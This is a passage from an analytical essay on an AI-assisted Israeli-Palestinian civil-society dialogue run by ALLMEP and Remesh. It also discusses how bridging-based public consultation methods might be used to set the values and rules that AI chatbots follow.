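These safeguards make influence more equal within the process but do not change who has power outside it. The organisers did not measure whether taking part made anyone more or less willing to push for structural change, so the objection is unresolved.

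### What came next

In June 2025, ALLMEP held a larger dialogue and a follow-up poll with about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders. They discussed how to end the war and advance a two-state solution, ahead of a peace conference in Paris and a UN conference in New York. ALLMEP's *Amidst Regional Escalation, Civil Society Took Center Stage in Paris* describes how the organisers combined the results with more than 80 reports and studies for use in eight working groups. The responses also contributed to a Call to Action, which ALLMEP delivered to the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. President Emmanuel Macron also received it and told the peacebuilders they had "provided the evidence" of a convergence between the two civil societies.

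Between February and September 2025, ALLMEP surveyed the general public on topics such as security, regional normalization and recognition of a Palestinian state. It reported that Israelis, Palestinians and Americans supported diplomacy, especially a regional agreement that included a Palestinian state, far more than annexation or prolonged conflict.

Reaching Palestinians was harder because, as Konya and colleagues noted, the West Bank and Gaza had no nationally representative online panel. They suggested holding the dialogue online with a diverse group, then putting the final vote to a representative sample through telephone and in-person interviews. The Paris Peace Forum reported that ALLMEP and Remesh planned to start work with the first online panel in Palestine in June 2025. These studies did not bring the Israeli and Palestinian publics into one dialogue. ALLMEP describes doing so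 as a longer-term aspiration.

The participants' 2024 demand for an international fund has since been at least partly met. On June 11th, 2026, Britain, Canada and Australia announced that they would launch and pay for an International Fund for Israeli-Palestinian Peace. The fact that the demand came first does not show that the dialogue contributed to their decision.

But the idea for the fund is much older. ALLMEP (2026) says that it conceived the fund in 2004, modelled on the International Fund for Ireland, and had championed it for around 15 years. Its other main goal was to give civil society a formal role in diplomacy. Two of the five demands from 2024 thus closely resemble ALLMEP's long-standing goals. ALLMEP also recruited the participants through its member organisations, which could benefit from both goals. Its campaign may have influenced the participants' demands more than those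 demands influenced the fund.

The dialogues could still have helped. ALLMEP says AI Pulse research has helped its advocacy, and a joint vote by Israelis and Palestinians is useful evidence to bring to a foreign ministry. But ALLMEP had been making its case for more than a decade before the vote, and nothing it has published shows that the vote changed a government's decision.

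## Can the same process decide which values an AI should follow?

People who disagree about politics, religion and medicine use the same chatbots, and each chatbot needs default rules for answering all of them. Companies should look for rules that people on every side can accept, which is close to what ALLMEP wanted from the peacebuilders. A company that writes the rules alone imposes its own values on its users, and if it holds a simple majority vote, the same minorities may lose every time.

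Konya and colleagues first developed the process for AI, in a 2023 project for an OpenAI programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. They refined it for a 2024 study before taking it to the peacebuilders. The 2023 project had itself drawn on peace negotiations, where points of common ground make harder issues easier to handle.

### Policies written with the public

The 2023 project produced guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Konya and colleagues ran the process once for each topic, with members of the American public. Each time, 200 to 300 people learned about the issue and discussed it in a collective dialogue. GPT-4 turned the answers with the highest max-min agreement into draft clauses, which experts improved. A second dialogue gathered comments on the draft, and a larger group voted on the final policy in a third.

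Each run took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people, who cast nearly 100,000 votes. A citizens' assembly can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, though its members spend far longer on the issue. Support for the three policies was 75–81% overall and 70–75% in the least supportive demographic group.

### Aims from the public, rules from experts

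People may reject a policy because they dislike its goal or because they expect it to fail. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), Konya and colleagues imagine Alice, who is judging a chatbot's answers to someone in a health crisis. Alice wants the person to survive but has no medical training, so she may prefer a harmful answer. Someone else with the same goal might make a different prediction, and the difference between their vote and Alice's would look like a disagreement about values.

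They therefore asked the public only about aims and left experts to work out how to achieve them. They tried this on three kinds of mental health question: general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk cases.

About 300 Americans described the outcomes they wanted a chatbot to bring about or avoid, and the values it should respect. GPT-4 drafted a list of aims from the statements with the broadest support, and seven mental health experts revised it. Another 300 or so Americans then voted on the revised list. An aim stayed if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group. The researchers call these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". One aim for high-risk cases was that "the user avoids impulsive actions".

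Support for the complete lists was 96–98% overall and at least 92% in every group. In total, 29% of participants were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% of Americans in a Pew survey. But the groups included people with different attitudes to AI, so enthusiasts alone could not have produced this much support.

The experts then wrote 9 to 27 rules for each kind of question, with help from GPT-4. One rule was that the AI should always acknowledge the user's distress immediately. For each aim, they judged whether each rule would help, hurt or make no difference. A rule's weight was the share of experts who said it would help minus the share who said it would hurt, averaged over all the aims. The average weight was a modest 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, though a rule written for one aim may have no effect on the others.

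Finally, GPT-4o graded how well an answer followed each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). The answer's score was the weighted average of these grades. If an answer follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2, its score is (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5.

To test the scores, mental health experts judged how well 65 answers served the aims. The correlation between their judgements and the scores was 0.841. Given one answer that the experts judged good and one that they judged bad, the good one would have the higher score about 96% of the time. Counting all the rules equally gave a correlation of 0.833, so the weights made little difference.

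So the scores are a reasonable substitute for expert opinion, at least on a small sample. The experts could still be wrong about what helps someone in distress, and the study did not follow real users to check.

### Why aims get more support than policies

Konya and colleagues compare the 96% support for these aims with the 76% support for an earlier policy. They suspect that people agree more readily on aims because they don't have to agree on what will work. This is plausible, but the comparison is loose, because nobody asked the same people to vote on both aims and a policy for the same problem. They also describe the earlier policy as one on mental health, which was not among the three topics of 2023, so they may mean the one on medical advice.

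Aims may also be popular because they are vague, as with some of the peacebuilders' statements. Few people would object to a chatbot helping a user avoid impulsive actions, but it is harder to decide what the chatbot should say to that user, and the public did not vote on that.

Leaving this to experts makes sense when the only question is what works, but aims can conflict. For non-urgent problems, the public wanted users to feel validated and reassured, but also not to end up with clinically inaccurate beliefs. Correcting a user's mistaken belief may make them feel less validated. How much reassurance to give up for accuracy is a question of values, on which experts have no special authority. The scoring formula sets this trade-off by counting every aim equally, even though the public had ranked the aims by preference.

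Mental health has a recognised profession that could help write an AI's rules on the subject. Israelis and Palestinians who agreed on peace and safety would still have to agree on whose experts should write the rules, and those experts might disagree about borders and security much as everyone else does.

### What the peace project inherited

The instructions for the single-group dialogues still show their origin in AI work. The 2024 study treated values as "deontological", meaning that they concern how one acts and not what results, and the Hebrew and Arabic instructions define them the same way. The Hebrew version gives the example of a chatbot, for which not judging the user's feelings is a value but not saying "I'm judging you" is only a specific behaviour.

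This definition suits a chatbot better than a peace movement, because peace and equality, two of the values the peacebuilders shared, are outcomes as much as ways of behaving.

The sample values may have influenced the form of the results. Each had a name, a colon and an explanation, and the published values of the Israeli Jews follow the same format with different content. The sample outcomes also included lasting peace and security in the region, and "safety" became one of the three shared visions. Peacebuilders would probably have mentioned safety anyway, but it would have been better to leave likely answers out of the instructions.

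### Public input in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have since tried other ways of consulting the public. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how its models should behave. Participants ranked four answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of intended model behavior. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

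Participants were in Alice's position because they judged answers rather than aims. OpenAI acknowledges that participants looked at individual conversations and may not have considered wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. Unlike the peace project, OpenAI also did not ask participants to vote on the final proposals.

*CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), shows how much disagreement a summary can hide. They published about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts, many of them written by the participants. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context.

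The researchers also made a shorter list for each prompt, of up to four compatible criteria with high average ratings. The list for the Senegal prompt contains neither of these two criteria. The researchers warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants, which is the problem that bridging-based ranking tries to avoid. Participants also never saw each other's criteria, so each criterion was rated only by its author. In a collective dialogue, other people would have voted on it.

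The Collective Intelligence Project asks the public about AI every other month. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Repeated rounds can show changes in opinion that a single vote would miss, but AI companies do not have to act on the results. *Democracy and AI*, the organisation's review of the year, warns that without alternatives, "private defaults become global rules".

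A more direct approach would be to train a model to write text that people on different sides approve of. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for X's Community Notes. One model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note. Software would use those predictions to estimate the note's bridging score, and training would reward the note-writing model for a high score.

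They worry mainly that the model could learn to write notes that persuade everyone but are false, or that it could settle into a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. To counter the blandness, they suggest also rewarding novelty.

The paper on Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback is a proposal. In a later field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters on the left, centre and right all gave AI-written notes more positive ratings than human-written ones, but this tested the notes, not the training method. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training based on citation counts, which measure popularity among scientists rather than agreement across a divide.

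### Minorities that nobody thought to name

Max-min agreement protects only the groups the organisers named in advance. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that protects every possible group. Ariel Procaccia co-wrote both that paper and the peacebuilding paper.

Their standard is a version of the "proportional veto core", which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives any set of people a power of veto in proportion to their numbers. They can block a statement if there is a set of alternatives that all of them prefer to it, and if

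share of all alternatives in that set > 1 − their share of the population

A group of 30% of the people can block a statement if they all prefer the same alternatives to it, and those alternatives make up more than 70% of all the statements. The core consists of the statements that no group can block.

Suppose there are three groups of 100 people and 100 possible statements. In each group, 84 people agree with one statement and 16 reject it. Its max-min agreement is 84%, the same as the lowest score among the ten peace statements. But suppose the 48 people who reject it are all deeply religious, and all prefer the same 85 statements to it. They are 16% of the population, so they can block the statement if they all prefer more than 84% of the alternatives to it. They prefer 85%, so they can block it.

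If the organisers had counted these 48 people as a separate group, the statement's max-min agreement would have been zero. But the organisers would have needed to know beforehand that religion mattered. If the 48 had rejected the statement for unrelated reasons and shared no such set of alternatives, they could not have blocked it.

One simple way to find a statement in the core is to start with 100 statements and have 99 people in turn remove the one they like least among those left. The last statement left is in the core. Any 16 of these people will have removed 16 statements, and each person liked the one they removed less than the final one. That leaves at most 83 statements that all 16 could prefer to the final one, and they would need at least 84 to block it.

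This guarantee covers only the people and statements in the sample. Chooi and colleagues extend it to a whole population, and to all the statements a language model might write, by adding a margin of error, ε, to the right-hand side of the condition. The number of statements and people needed grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the margin takes about four times as many. This number does not depend on the size of the population.

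The formula still requires nearly 11,000 statements, and about as many people, for a margin of 0.1 and 95% certainty. Asking people to pick their least favourite from thousands of statements is impractical, and having them choose between pairs instead would take about 58 million votes. With only 20 statements, the same procedure takes 190 votes but gives a much weaker guarantee.

But small samples did well in their simulations. They used a language model to play 100 voters with different backgrounds, and sampled 20 voters and 20 statements at a time. A similar veto method nearly always chose a statement in or very close to the core for all 100 voters and 100 statements, but real people may be less predictable than the simulated voters.

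The veto core is also designed to choose one statement from many competing ones, but the peacebuilders wanted a list, and someone could rank recognising trauma below a ceasefire without rejecting it. The veto core would be more useful for choosing between different wordings of the same demand, or between rival rules for an AI.

### Writing and revising a shared statement

Chooi and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. In that system, a language model writes many possible group statements based on participants' opinions. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule uses those rankings to choose one statement, which participants then criticise.

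The voting rule favours majorities. Suppose the model writes 99 neutral statements, which everyone considers equally good, and one that insults a minority. If slightly more than half of the participants prefer the insult, it wins. Under the veto core, the minority could block it. In the simulations, however, the Habermas Machine's voting rule usually came close to the core, so such cases may be rare.

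In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) defend the Habermas Machine, which several of them helped to build. They report that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards. They also argue that Remesh and Polis make too little use of what people write. Voting on separate statements shows what people agree with, but it can miss their reasons, which matter for finding a compromise.

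The peace project gives this criticism some support, since a conversation, not a vote, produced the distinction between explaining the October 7th attack and justifying it. Konya and colleagues themselves suggest letting future participants criticise and revise statements before a final vote.

The original Habermas Machine experiments used groups of no more than five people. Tessler and colleagues warn that in large groups, seeking the most approval could produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 "tables" of ten, finding common ground at each, and then combining the results in stages. They note that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or other languages, which would be a serious problem for a dialogue in Hebrew and Arabic.

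### From ten statements to rules for an AI

The peacebuilders could read and vote on the exact statements that ALLMEP published, so they could catch the language model's mistakes in the final vote. People can vote on an AI's rules, but not on most of its answers, because it is constantly used in new situations. The model still has to interpret the rules after the vote, and voters can't catch its mistakes at that stage. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that its models should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which different readers could apply very differently.

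Rules can also conflict in ways that the ten statements did not. A letter can demand both a ceasefire and a reconstruction plan, but a chatbot often has to choose between rules. In one of the CoVal prompts, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The criteria included stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgemental tone. Both may be popular, but they are hard to meet in one answer, and voting on each separately would not show which matters more.

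Someone also has to choose the groups and the questions. The three groups in the peace project followed a well-known political division, but the developer of a chatbot used all over the world could divide its users by country, religion, language or many other things. The questions matter just as much. Both sides reviewed the peace project's questions, but in its 2025 survey OpenAI chose the prompts itself, included only people who could read English, and decided internally which proposals to adopt. It also said that public input was less likely to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy.
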